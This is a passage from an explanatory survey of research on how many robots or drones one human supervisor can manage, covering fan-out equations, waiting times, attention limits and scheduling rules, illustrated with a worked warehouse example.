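In the first test, the eight participants ran eight races each, with 18 robots and 10 targets. Obstacles filled 35 percent of the maze. There were three types of robot. A simple robot drove straight at its goal and stopped at any obstacle. A bouncing robot deflected off obstacles but got trapped in dead ends. A planning robot could see a certain distance around itself and planned a path within that area. Participants controlled all three types by dragging a marker to where the robot should go. The second test was the same except that obstacles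 filled 22 percent of the maze.

| Robot | Obstacles | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Computed interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

In this experiment, better robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out, the number of robots one person could control. Together they raised it about sixfold, from 1.46 to 9.09, with no change in the controls. A figure such as "nine robots per person" therefore means little without a description of the robots and their surroundings.

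### How much the maze tests prove

Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time directly, so they tested the equation using a value they called interaction effort, which is activity time divided by fan-out. If the equation was right, interaction effort should have been the same for all three robots because their controls were the same. Within each test, they found no statistically significant difference between the robot types.

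They calculated the effort from the equation they were testing, which weakens the result. Steady effort values show that fan-out rises in proportion to activity time, but do not establish that the factor connecting the two is the time a person spends on a robot.

The way they measured the two quantities makes the problem worse. Suppose a participant gives n commands in a session of length T. The total time that robots spend active is n × AT, since each command produces one stretch of activity. The same total is also FO × T, where FO is the average number of active robots. Therefore

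AT / FO = T / n

The right-hand side is the average time between commands, so the tests found that people gave commands at about the same rate whether the robots were simple or clever. We would expect this if the person was the bottleneck. But the time between commands equals the interaction time only if the person is never idle. In the warehouse, the time between commands is 1 minute with 20 robots and 2.1 minutes with five, although every request takes 1 minute. Using 18 robots made idleness less likely, but Olsen and Wood did not check for it separately.

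Eight participants are also too few to conclude much from the lack of a significant difference. In the easier maze, the computed effort for bouncing robots was 26 percent higher than for planning robots. That difference is about as large as the effect Olsen and Wood attributed to a worse screen in their third test.

For that test, they repeated the first one with the screen resolution cut from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so the maze no longer fitted and people had to scroll. Computed effort rose by 25 percent for bouncing robots, 26 percent for planning robots and 46 percent for simple ones. A worse interface should take more effort, so the increase supports using the measure to compare interfaces. But effort was significantly higher for simple robots than for the other two types, which is inconsistent with the equation. Fan-out for simple robots was only 1.12, so people were busy with one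 robot nearly all the time. They spent that time entering commands and did very little planning, so the work had changed.

The fourth test varied the robots' speed. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, so its activity time is shorter even though it is no less intelligent. For simple robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 at the lowest speed to 0.89 at the highest, where people could not keep even one robot going all the time. Computed effort rose from 3.05 to 3.67. For bouncing robots, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attributed the drop in effort to the reduced need for monitoring and context switching when fewer robots are active.

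If that explanation is right, interaction time grows with the team, and the equation needs a different value for each team size. It may also explain why effort looked steady in the first two tests. Planning robots had the largest active teams, which should add to the monitoring, but they also took over some of the problem solving, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. An employer who enlarges a fleet without improving the robots would add to the monitoring without reducing the problem solving.

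The simulated robots never crashed or fell into holes. Olsen and Wood acknowledged that people would trust real robots less and so leave them alone for shorter periods. They expected the equation to hold anyway, with smaller numbers.

### Predicting a team from single robots

In 2005, Crandall and colleagues set out to estimate neglect time and interaction time for one robot at a time and use these to predict how a whole team would perform. They gave people a second task to keep them from stepping in early.

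Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. A student worked on a robot for as long as seemed necessary and then clicked a button to leave it. The computer kept the student from returning for a random period, up to 60 seconds for the most autonomous robots. In the meantime the student guided a second robot or added and subtracted two-digit numbers. The computer tracked how fast each robot was approaching its goal, as a fraction of the fastest possible approach. The fraction was negative when a robot drove the wrong way.

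This produced two curves, one showing how a robot's performance decays during neglect and one showing how it recovers once the person returns. Recovery starts late because the person first has to work out what is going on, and the robot may get worse in the meantime, so she has to return before performance reaches the threshold. Choosing a threshold fixes the neglect time (NT). The interaction time (IT) is the average time that students spent on a robot after that much neglect. A lower threshold allows longer neglect but may also lead to longer interaction, so each robot has a range of possible NT and IT pairs.

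The students steered some robots by joystick, told others what to do at the next intersection, and gave others a series of points to visit. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots with a series of points were still at about 40 percent of their capacity, while the others were at or near zero. Crandall and colleagues then compared intersection commands and series of points again, using a real robot in a condemned building and eight students who played Tetris as the second task. The robot's estimate of its position was not always exact, so points on the map ended up in slightly wrong places. Intersection commands now gave better performance at first, although performance still decayed faster than with a series of points, so neglect times measured in simulation evidently need to be checked on the real robot.

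The method takes a lot of data, because performance depends on how long the robot was neglected, how long ago the person returned to it and how complex the maze is. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich smoothed the measurements across neighbouring combinations of these factors, because covering every combination would have taken an impractical number of people.

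#### Is a mixed team feasible?

With the pairs of NT and IT in hand, Crandall and colleagues could ask whether one person could manage a team of different robots. They call a team feasible if the supervisor can help all the other robots during each robot's neglect time:

NTᵢ ≥ sum of ITⱼ over all other robots j, for every robot i

Ten warehouse robots meet this condition because, for any one of them, the other nine need a total of 9 minutes. Eleven robots do not meet it. In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) had used the simpler condition that the robots' attention demands add up to no more than 1. The two conditions give the same answer for identical robots but can give very different answers for mixed teams.

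Suppose one of the robots is an old model that runs for only 4 minutes before it needs its minute of help. Under the 2005 condition, the other robots' help must fit into those 4 minutes, so the team can have only five members. Under the 2003 condition, the old robot takes 20 percent of the supervisor's time and the others take 10 percent each, so the team can have nine. Nine is possible if the times never vary, because in every ten minutes the supervisor can help the old robot twice, five minutes apart, and each of the eight others once. The 2005 condition gives a lower limit because it allows only one visit to each robot per round.

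In other cases, the sum of attention demands makes a team look easier to supervise than it is. For example, one robot might run for a minute and then need 10 seconds of help, while another runs for an hour and then needs 5 minutes. Together they take up only 22 percent of the supervisor's time. But whenever she starts the 5-minute job, the other robot stops within a minute and may wait 4 minutes or more unless she interrupts the job. The 2005 condition correctly rules out this team. Someone who has to justify a staffing level would do well to check both the sum and the 2005 condition.

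#### Predicting how well the team will do

To predict a team's performance, Crandall and colleagues considered every combination of NT and IT that the robots' curves allowed and chose the feasible combination with the highest total performance. The prediction therefore assumes that the supervisor divides her attention in the best possible way and deals with one robot at a time, and that the robots' tasks do not affect one another.

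They measured the curves with 13 people and tested the predictions on 24 others, who each managed three robots searching a maze for nine goals. The person told some robots which way to go at intersections, while others planned their own route to a marker the person placed on the map. Each team had from zero to three of these more autonomous robots, and the mazes had three levels of difficulty.

Predicted and actual completion times were close in the easiest mazes. In harder mazes, teams in which at least two robots needed intersection commands finished much faster than predicted, because people had stopped trying to keep all three robots busy. They stationed the robots in different parts of the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one, and ignored the others. The model had predicted no benefit from a third robot in these conditions, so its predictions at least identified where people would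 be overloaded. It also ranked the teams almost correctly, which is enough for choosing between designs.

The participants did better than their predicted limit by ignoring robots, which was safe because a parked robot in a simulated maze harms nobody. A supervisor whose machines are moving among people can ignore a machine only if she can first bring it to a safe stop.

### The same ratio in 2026

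Engineers still use the bare ratio. *Reverse to Advance*, the 2026 work on robot arms mentioned earlier, estimates the load on one operator of N arms as

utilization = N × (intervention time) / (autonomous running time)

This is N divided by a fan-out of the form NT/IT (neglect time over interaction time). The figures come from runs with a single robot arm, which worked until it failed to reset the scene and a person had to do it.

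| Task | Running time (seconds) | Intervention time (seconds) | Utilization with ten arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a disk on a rod | 2,472 | 21 | 8.5% |
| Handling a brush | 1,030 | 23 | 22.3% |
| Handling a computer mouse | 1,909 | 45 | 23.6% |
| Handling a test tube | 1,365 | 42 | 30.8% |

Applying the fan-out equation to the disk figures would give about 118 arms per person, a number *Reverse to Advance* does not claim. The paper presents the estimate as an extrapolation, since nobody ran ten arms together. Measurements on one arm also leave out the time a person would need to choose among ten arms and recall what each was doing.

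Its warning that averages do not limit waits applies to every version of the equation, because a ratio stays the same when both of its terms grow in proportion. In a second warehouse, each robot might run for 90 minutes and then need 10 minutes of help. Fan-out is still ten. With ten robots, the supervisor's utilization is still 83 percent under the repairman model, but the average wait is 20 minutes instead of 2. If a stopped robot has to get help within five minutes, the average wait is short enough in the first warehouse but too long in the second, even though their fan-out is the same.

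## Waiting time, overload and lower estimates, 2005 to 2014

The fan-out equation predicts that the warehouse supervisor can handle ten robots, but it ignores the time each robot waits for help, which is 2.0 minutes according to the repairman model. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added these waits to the equation and measured them as people supervised simulated drones. Most of the waiting they recorded happened because the supervisor hadn't noticed that a drone needed help.

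### Adding waits to the equation

Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of waiting. An interaction wait is the time a drone waits for instructions while the supervisor works on its problem. A queue wait is the time it waits while she is busy with another drone. An unnoticed wait occurs when she doesn't realise that the drone needs her, and it can last from seconds to minutes. They attribute unnoticed waits to a loss of situation awareness, which is her knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A drone can start to need help suddenly, as when an engine fails, or gradually, as when its navigation system drifts, which is presumably easier to miss.

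The interaction wait is already part of interaction time (IT), so only the other two go into the new term, wait time (WT):

WT = sum of queue waits + sum of unnoticed waits

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

For ten warehouse robots, IT + WT is 3 minutes, so fan-out falls from ten to 9/3 + 1, or four. But the 2.0-minute wait is for a team of ten. Robots in a smaller team wait less, so the same equation gives a higher fan-out. The waits below come from the repairman model, which assumes that the supervisor notices every problem immediately.

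| Robots in the team | Mean wait (minutes) | Corrected fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The corrected fan-out equals the team size at about six robots. Each robot's round lasts NT + IT + WT, and the robot is out of action for IT + WT of that time. The corrected fan-out is the length of the round divided by the time out of action, so a team of that size has one robot out of action on average. The original equation gives the team size at which the supervisor runs out of time. With six robots she is busy only 56 percent of the time, so she could take on more if longer waits were acceptable.

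Cummings and Mitchell justify the new term by saying that waits in effect lengthen the interaction, but this is true only for the robot. While robot 7 waits in the queue, the supervisor is helping robot 4, and the equation already counts that minute as robot 4's interaction time. If robot 7 is waiting because she hasn't noticed that it needs help, she may not be working at all. The corrected equation is better understood as a standard of service than as a measure of how much work she can do. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

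### Twelve people with four drones each

In the experiment, each of 12 participants supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy targets within set times. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The participant monitored them, changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and usually gave the orders to arm and fire. Nine of the participants had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones on real missions.

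The researchers gave each participant one of four kinds of decision support:

- The manual version was a table of times and next actions.
- The passive version showed the same information as a colour-coded timeline.
- The active version added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule.
- The super-active version armed and fired the weapons itself, after giving the participant 30 seconds to veto each action.

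After at least 90 minutes of training, everyone did two half-hour sessions. One had seven events that required a change of plan, and the other had thirteen.

| Kind of wait | How the researchers counted it | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 81.5 | 57.6 |
| Queue | While the participant finished with another drone before moving straight to this one | 35.0 | 43.4 |
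| Unnoticed | While a drone needed attention and the participant was not doing anything | 263.7 | 239.7 |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Typically, a participant forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger area. Queueing, the only kind of waiting in the repairman model, was about 9 percent of the total.

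The researchers could not directly observe whether someone had noticed a problem, so they inferred it from inactivity, using mouse clicks and time stamps. Someone studying the map to decide which of two drones to help first would have looked the same in this data as someone who had missed both problems. Some of the unnoticed time may therefore have been thinking time. But unnoticed waits were more than seven times as long as queue waits, so they would probably still be longer even with a good deal of this kind of error.

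With the waits included, estimated capacity in the harder session fell by 36 percent for the super-active aid and by up to 67 percent for the others. These drops were calculated, and because every participant had four drones throughout, the experiment did not test whether anyone would have failed with more. Only three people used each aid, and Cummings and Mitchell warn that this limits how far the results generalise. The comparison between workloads is stronger because all twelve people did both sessions. Queue waits and unnoticed waits were both significantly longer in the harder session.

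### Why a scheduling aid made the queues longer

To prevent queues, the active aid searched the schedule for times when several drones would need the participant at once, highlighted them, and recommended a remedy, such as asking to hit one target later. But in the harder session, drones waited in queues significantly longer with this aid than with the super-active aid, and there was about as much queueing as with the plain table.

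This aid produced the worst performance of the four because of how people responded to its recommendations. Each recommendation removed one conflict but sometimes created another later in the schedule, which required a further change. Participants became absorbed in resolving conflicts that were still some way off and lost track of what their drones were currently doing. Most of the queueing came late in the sessions, in a few large queues that formed when several difficult changes of plan were needed. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an earlier and longer account of the experiment, explains that the display led people to try to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once, which overwhelmed them.

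If this explanation is right, inattention partly caused the queue. A log would show several drones waiting for a busy operator, but not that she had earlier missed the chance to deal with them one at a time.

The super-active aid did best on several measures, but Mitchell and colleagues report that it also led to more drones destroying friendly targets by mistake. With this aid, a drone fired after 30 seconds unless its supervisor objected, whereas with the others it circled until she gave an order. Automation that acts by default shortens waits, but a distracted supervisor may not know that she has a deadline to object.

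### Is the corrected figure an upper limit?

In the maze experiment, twelve people used two to eight robots to collect objects, and the best results came with four to six robots. Crandall and Cummings compared this range with four ways of estimating fan-out. Unlike the original equation, the equation that includes waiting time gave nearly the same answer whichever team size supplied the data. But its answers were below the observed range, so the figure is safer to use as a cautious estimate than as an upper limit.

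The same experiment showed that the best team size depends on what one counts. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" and destroyed any simulated robots still inside. The number of objects collected rose until teams had six robots and then levelled off, but losses were clearly higher with six robots than with four. Participants misjudged how fast the robots moved, or sent too many into the maze near the end. An employer who looked only at output would choose six robots per person, but four would be the better choice if a loss meant an injury.

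Crandall and Cummings then replaced the equation with a simulation built from four measured components: how a robot performs with attention, how it performs without attention, which robot the person chooses next, and how long the choice takes. Each component was a range of outcomes with their probabilities instead of a single average. The simulation predicted the number of objects collected reasonably well for team sizes close to the one that supplied the data, but less well for sizes further away, probably because people treat robots differently when they have more of them.

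Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, tested this approach with 64 people. The model predicted fairly well what would happen when the interface or the vehicles' autonomy changed. The study also showed that people are poor judges of their own limits. On average, participants couldn't manage more than six vehicles effectively. Those given eight could have kept up their performance by leaving two outside the maze. Some did, but on average they sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. In the last minute they hurriedly redirected vehicles towards the exits, often too late to save them.

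This makes it risky to rely on supervisors to report that they have too many machines. A supervisor may accept ten robots and discover that ten is too many only when several need her attention at once.

### Busier supervisors notice problems later

In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) describe an experiment with 74 people who supervised a mixed team of simulated vehicles. When their workload, measured as utilization, was high, they took longer to turn to a vehicle that needed them. The researchers called these delays "wait times due to operator attention inefficiencies".

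They then built the relationship into a simulation, which *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) describes in detail. The simulation is built around a queue with one server, as in the repairman model, but the simulated supervisor does not notice a task at once. The simulation calculates how busy she is, reads the average noticing delay for that level of utilization from a curve, and adds it to the task's wait. Donmez and colleagues found that including this delay made the simulation reproduce their data more accurately and improved its predictions for other mixes of vehicles.

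Suppose a stopped robot in the warehouse goes unnoticed for half a minute on average when the supervisor has five robots, and for 2 minutes when she has ten. These delays are invented for illustration, and the rest follows from the repairman model.

| Robots | Unnoticed (minutes) | In the queue (minutes) | Total wait (minutes) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 45% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 74% |

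With ten robots, unnoticed problems again lengthen the wait and make the supervisor look less busy. More than half of the 3.5 minutes passes before she starts to respond.

Nehme also found that waits varied less in the simulation than among real participants, partly because the simulation gave every task at a given level of utilization the same average noticing delay. The simulation may therefore predict the mean wait well but underestimate how often a machine waits past its deadline. Waits were also the result most sensitive to errors in the measured help times, so predicting them requires measuring those times carefully.

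In most of these experiments, people both watched the vehicles and helped them, so it is hard to tell how many vehicles a person could watch if that were the whole job. A more recent experiment, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, separated the two tasks by having 24 people monitor between three and nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburb. Earlier estimates had ranged from two to twelve vehicles. Stewart Birrell of Coventry University said the result was five, enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the person.

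### Alerting the supervisor in time

If the main problem is noticing, an alarm is an obvious remedy. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) at the US Naval Research Laboratory used the terms of the fan-out equation to decide when to sound one. Their model predicts, while a person is supervising drones, whether she is about to let a particular one fly into a hazard. It does not estimate how many drones she can supervise.

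*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, explains how the model works. An eye tracker records where the person looks. The model uses how long she looked at the drone and hazard in question as a proxy for the unnoticed wait, and how many times she looked at irrelevant objects as a proxy for the queue. In place of neglect time, it uses the time between the drone's path first crossing a hazard and the drone reaching that hazard, which is really a deadline. Every half second the model calculates the probability of damage, and when that passes a threshold, the hazard flashes on the screen.

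In experiments by Breslow and colleagues, these alerts halved the rate of damage compared with no alerts. This is good evidence that many failures were failures of attention, since the alerts gave people no extra time and did none of the work for them.

Gartenberg and colleagues studied the errors that remained. Participants controlled five drones among eighteen hazards, and every four seconds one hazard jumped to a new place. They also had to search photographs for objects, and could not command the drones while searching. The researchers distinguished people who never looked at the danger, those who looked too late to act, and those who looked in time but turned to something else first and never returned to it. Alerts given as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard led to more errors of memory and planning. The model's alerts came later, when the danger was more urgent, and led to more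 errors of perception.

An early alert therefore does not guarantee a timely response, because a busy person may postpone the task and then forget it. The record of the alert could also make her look more negligent than someone whose alert came too late to be useful.

Alerts also have to be accurate. In a study by Gartenberg and colleagues, participants made more errors when a random hazard flashed than when the dangerous one did. A false alarm takes time even if it misleads no one. Suppose each warehouse robot raises one false alarm per round and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to dismiss it. Each robot then takes up 80 seconds of her time every 10 minutes, and fan-out falls from ten to seven before any waits are counted. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) revised the fan-out equation to include the extra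 demands of false alarms. In their experiments with real and simulated humanoid soccer robots, predicted fan-out dropped significantly in every case, whether the robots were remotely controlled or partly autonomous.

### How busy a supervisor should be

A common rule is that a supervisor should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell report that several studies found significantly worse performance above this level. They cite Schmidt's queueing analysis of air traffic control, a book by Rouse, and an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain. In the repairman model, seven warehouse robots keep the supervisor busy 64 percent of the time and eight keep her busy 71 percent, so under this rule she could supervise at most seven.

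Queueing theory does not explain a limit of 70 percent, because waits grow ever more steeply as utilization rises but do not jump at that point. If performance does drop sharply there, the cause must be how people behave under load, such as noticing problems later. The level at which this happens may well differ between jobs.

A supervisor can also easily satisfy the rule for the wrong reason, because missing problems lowers her utilization. In the example with noticing delays, the supervisor of ten robots was only slightly above the limit, and she would have been within it if she had missed more problems.

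#### Too little to do

The least busy supervisor is not necessarily the safest. Cummings and Mitchell note that people with little to do can also lose track of a situation through boredom and complacency. Nehme included this effect in his simulation by making the supervisor slower to notice events at low utilization. When he compared the simulation with data from an earlier search-and-rescue experiment, it underestimated how often people with only two vehicles attended to them, so he concluded that the penalty for low utilization was too high.

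People with little to do seem to make more work for themselves. In Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, participants with small teams tended to micromanage, changing goals and routes whenever a robot seemed to behave erratically. Nehme's participants spent an average of 24.4 seconds on each visual search in a condition where they were busy 64 percent of the time, and 27.6 seconds in one where they were busy 54 percent of the time. He notes that this does not prove the lighter load caused the slower work.

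Boredom could still be a danger in real jobs. The maze missions lasted eight minutes, and the highest scorer won a $100 gift certificate, so they provide very little evidence about boredom in someone who watches reliable machines through a night shift.

#### Spare capacity

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, argue that a supervisor should have fewer robots than she can handle. They had 48 people, working alone or in pairs, search a simulated area for bombs and, in some conditions, mines. People in pairs each kept at least 35 percent fewer robots active than people working alone. When searching for both bombs and mines, they also answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander and felt less time pressure.

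The pairs had more capacity to spare but did not get much more done. When searching only for bombs, people working alone found 5 on average and pairs found about 7, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other condition, people working alone found 28 mines and pairs found about 30. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the task, since most of the mines were near the entrances of buildings and the rest were increasingly hard to find.

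They then simulated what spare capacity could achieve. The simulated robots spend 90 percent of each round on their own and 10 percent with the supervisor, the same ratio as in the warehouse, so their fan-out is ten. A robot's performance rises steadily while she works with it and declines steadily while she is away. If she has spare time, she can return before performance falls to the lowest acceptable level and raise it further. The team as a whole performed best when she supervised five robots instead of ten, which left half of her capacity free. Two supervisors with five robots each also outperformed one with ten, even after a 20 percent deduction for communication between the supervisors.

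This result depends heavily on how the model defines performance. At full load, each robot starts a round at zero, rises to a tenth of its maximum performance during the supervisor's visit, and falls back to zero. It works at a twentieth of its maximum on average, so extra attention could raise its performance a great deal. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their assumptions. They also left out errors and the time needed to switch between robots.

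The warehouse robots either run or stand still, so visiting one while it is running has no benefit. Spare capacity helps only by shortening the waits of stopped robots. In the repairman model, a second supervisor who takes over five of the ten robots cuts the average wait by three quarters but adds only about one running robot, so an employer who counts only running robots would probably not hire her.

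## Choosing which robot gets attention next, 2006 to 2022

A supervisor with several robots waiting has to choose which one to help first. The fan-out equation doesn't help with this choice because it contains only averages. In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2006), Mau and Dolan asked in what order a person should help waiting robots, as well as how many she can handle.

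### Three robots and three rules

Suppose robots 2, 5 and 8 in the warehouse call within a second of one another, in that order, just as the supervisor becomes free. Two of them have faults that take longer than the usual minute to fix. To meet a robot's deadline, she only has to start the repair in time, not finish it.

| Robot | Help needed (minutes) | Deadline (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
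| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.5 |

She could take them in order of arrival, take the shortest job first, or take the robot with the nearest deadline first.

| Rule | Order | Help starts at (minutes) | Reached too late | Mean wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 2, 5, 8 | 0, 3, 4 | Robot 8 | 2.3 |
| Shortest job first | 5, 8, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Robot 2 | 1.3 |
| Most urgent first | 2, 8, 5 | 0, 3, 5 | Robot 5 | 2.7 |

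Each rule loses a different robot. No order would save all three, because helping any two takes longer than the third can wait. Shortest job first has the lowest average wait, so a manager who looked only at averages would prefer it.

If robot 5 could wait 6 minutes instead of 4, most urgent first would save all three robots, while the other rules would still lose one each. But this rule does badly when the urgent job is long. Suppose one robot needs 10 minutes of help and can wait only 1 minute, while three others need 1 minute each and can wait 5. Taking the urgent robot first loses the other three, while taking the short jobs first loses only the urgent one. The better choice depends on how much harm each robot would do, which can't be determined from its deadline.

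### Putting long jobs last

Mau and Dolan wanted to minimise a team's total downtime, which is the time robots spend waiting plus the time the help takes. They treated all robots as equally important and set no deadlines. Taking the shortest job first achieves this if every request is already in the queue, but a new one may arrive while the supervisor is working. Suppose she has started on a job that takes a₁ minutes, and after Δt minutes another robot calls with a job that takes a₂. If she would have to restart an interrupted job from the beginning, the two robots' total downtime is

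2a₁ + a₂ − Δt if she finishes the first job

a₁ + 2a₂ + Δt if she switches

Switching is therefore better only if a₂ + 2Δt < a₁. A supervisor who is 30 seconds into a 3-minute job should switch to a 1-minute job, but after a minute on the long job she gains nothing by switching.

Mau and Dolan simulated 25 robots that each asked for help once within a period of 180 time units. Help took about 5, 25 or 45 units. Dividing the period by the average help time gives 7.2 robots. The simulated operator helped 6.6 robots on average under first come, first served, and 11.1 under Mau and Dolan's own rule, which combines the switching test with shortest job first. When all jobs took about 15 units, the difference between the two rules almost disappeared.

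The gain is less impressive than it looks. Twenty-five robots need roughly 625 units of work, so most of it would remain undone after 180 units under any rule. The new rule reaches more robots largely by putting off the long repairs, which Mau and Dolan acknowledge may wait a very long time.

In *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan (2007) concluded from further simulations that fan-out is a lower bound on the largest team a person can manage. The drone researchers of the previous section treated their corrected fan-out as an upper limit. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about the supervisor. In the 2006 work, the supervisor follows the recommended order and the robots estimate their own help times accurately, whereas the people in the drone experiment often failed to notice that a drone needed them.

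### Software that tells people which robot to serve

Overloaded people do not reliably find a good order for attending to their machines on their own. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe two overloaded participants in the four-drone experiment. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a danger area. These are only two people, but the comparison suggests that deliberately neglecting some machines can work better than trying to serve them all.

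In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested whether software could choose which robot a person should attend to next. Their "attention scheduling hypothesis" was that a computer can direct a person to a particular robot without making her less effective. In two experiments, people searched a simulated office building for disaster victims through the robots' cameras, marked the victims on a map, and steered failed robots out of trouble. Each person did one 15-minute session under each of three conditions.

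The experiment with six robots produced data from 30 people. They worked without alarms, with a panel that listed every failed robot, or with a panel that showed only the robot that had failed first and moved to the next once the person had dealt with it. All failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered and the two panels should have worked equally well.

People found about the same number of victims under all three conditions. But failed robots waited a total of 933 seconds for someone to select them with the full list, 1,120 seconds with single alarms, and 1,210 seconds with no alarms. Only the full list made the wait significantly shorter than no alarms did.

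In the other experiment, 30 people supervised eight robots with four kinds of failure, which took different amounts of time to fix. This time, one of the single-alarm panels always showed the shortest repair first. In theory, this order completes the most repairs, so that panel should have beaten the full list unless people with the list were already choosing the shortest repair first.

| Average per session | Full list | Single alarms, shortest first | Single alarms, order of failure |
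|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

People with single alarms therefore did worse at repairs than the hypothesis predicted, but they missed fewer victims, perhaps because they gave less attention to choosing robots.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that switching to another robot is harder when people are told to do it than when they choose to, because they may know nothing about the robot's situation and have to work it out. Alternatively, they suggest, people made less use of the prescribed order because it conflicted with what they wanted to do. The experiments do not show which explanation is right. The single-alarm panels also hid the other failures, so people lost information as well as choice. A panel that listed every failure but still fixed the order would have separated the effects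 of these two losses.

An earlier report on the eight-robot experiment, *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012), was more hopeful. It stressed that shortest-first was statistically indistinguishable from the best condition on every measure except missed victims, and concluded that software can schedule a person's attention effectively.

#### The cost of an assigned robot

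*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) shows more directly the time lost to an assigned switch. The study reused the eight-minute maze mission, with eight robots, and scored each team by the objects it collected minus the robots it lost. For each minute, a schedule ranked the situations a robot could be in, such as having no goal or being ready to pick up an object. With 24 possible rankings for each of the eight minutes, there are about 110 billion schedules. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far. Their simulation predicted that following the chosen schedule would raise the score by nearly three points.

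Twelve people then tried three versions of the interface, in which they chose robots freely, saw recommended robots highlighted, or clicked "Next" to let the computer choose. Average scores were lowest when the computer chose, but the differences were not significant. People took 1.6 seconds longer per robot when the computer chose than when they chose freely, apparently because they sometimes had to work out what was happening to the robot. This delay would add less than 3 percent to a one-minute request in the warehouse. The maze tasks were much shorter, and the simulation predicted that such a delay would lower the score substantially.

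The predictions were fragile. A computer upgrade accidentally made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average visual search from 20 seconds to 15 and made the original prediction quite inaccurate.

Eight of the twelve participants liked the highlighted recommendations best. Eight liked automatic selection least, although people rated their workload lower with it. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should be used to guide a person's attention rather than dictate it. The study was small and found no significant difference in scores, so the support for this conclusion comes more from the longer handling times and participants' frustration than from the scores.

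### Robots that decide not to ask

A robot can also shorten the queue by not joining it. In 1969 the economist P. Naor modelled customers who look at a queue and decide whether to join it or balk, the queueing theory term for leaving without joining. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018) applied the idea to robots that can either wait for help or carry on alone.

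In Naor's model, R is the value of getting help, C is the cost of each minute in the queue, and m is the rate at which the server finishes requests. A customer who finds n others there joins if

R − n × C/m ≥ 0

The threshold is therefore Rm/C, rounded down. If helping a warehouse robot is worth $3, waiting costs $1 a minute and each request takes a minute, the robot joins the queue when three or fewer others are ahead of it and otherwise carries on alone.

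Raeissi and Farinelli saw two problems with using this rule for robots. There is no obvious way to set R and C, and the rule leaves out what happens if a robot carries on alone and fails. So they had robots learn by trial and error when to ask for help. Five simulated boats on a water-monitoring mission faced three kinds of trouble. Without help, a boat had a 90 percent chance of failing if its battery was low, 40 percent if it had to cross a dangerous area, and 20 percent if it was about to lose its connection. A boat earned less for asking for help when the queue was long. It earned a small reward for carrying on alone and succeeding, and received a penalty for failing that shrank as the queue grew.

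After more than 4,000 practice missions, the boats that could see how many others were waiting did best. Their total idle time was up to 68 percent lower than when every boat joined the queue and got help in order of arrival. They also waited 40 percent less on average than boats that learned without seeing the queue.

The operator was also simulated, so the result doesn't show how a person would cope with boats that ask for help only some of the time. Failures only added time, which is why Raeissi and Farinelli considered some of them acceptable. With warehouse robots working among people, the size of the reward for continuing without help would determine how much risk those people faced.

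### Learning whom to help

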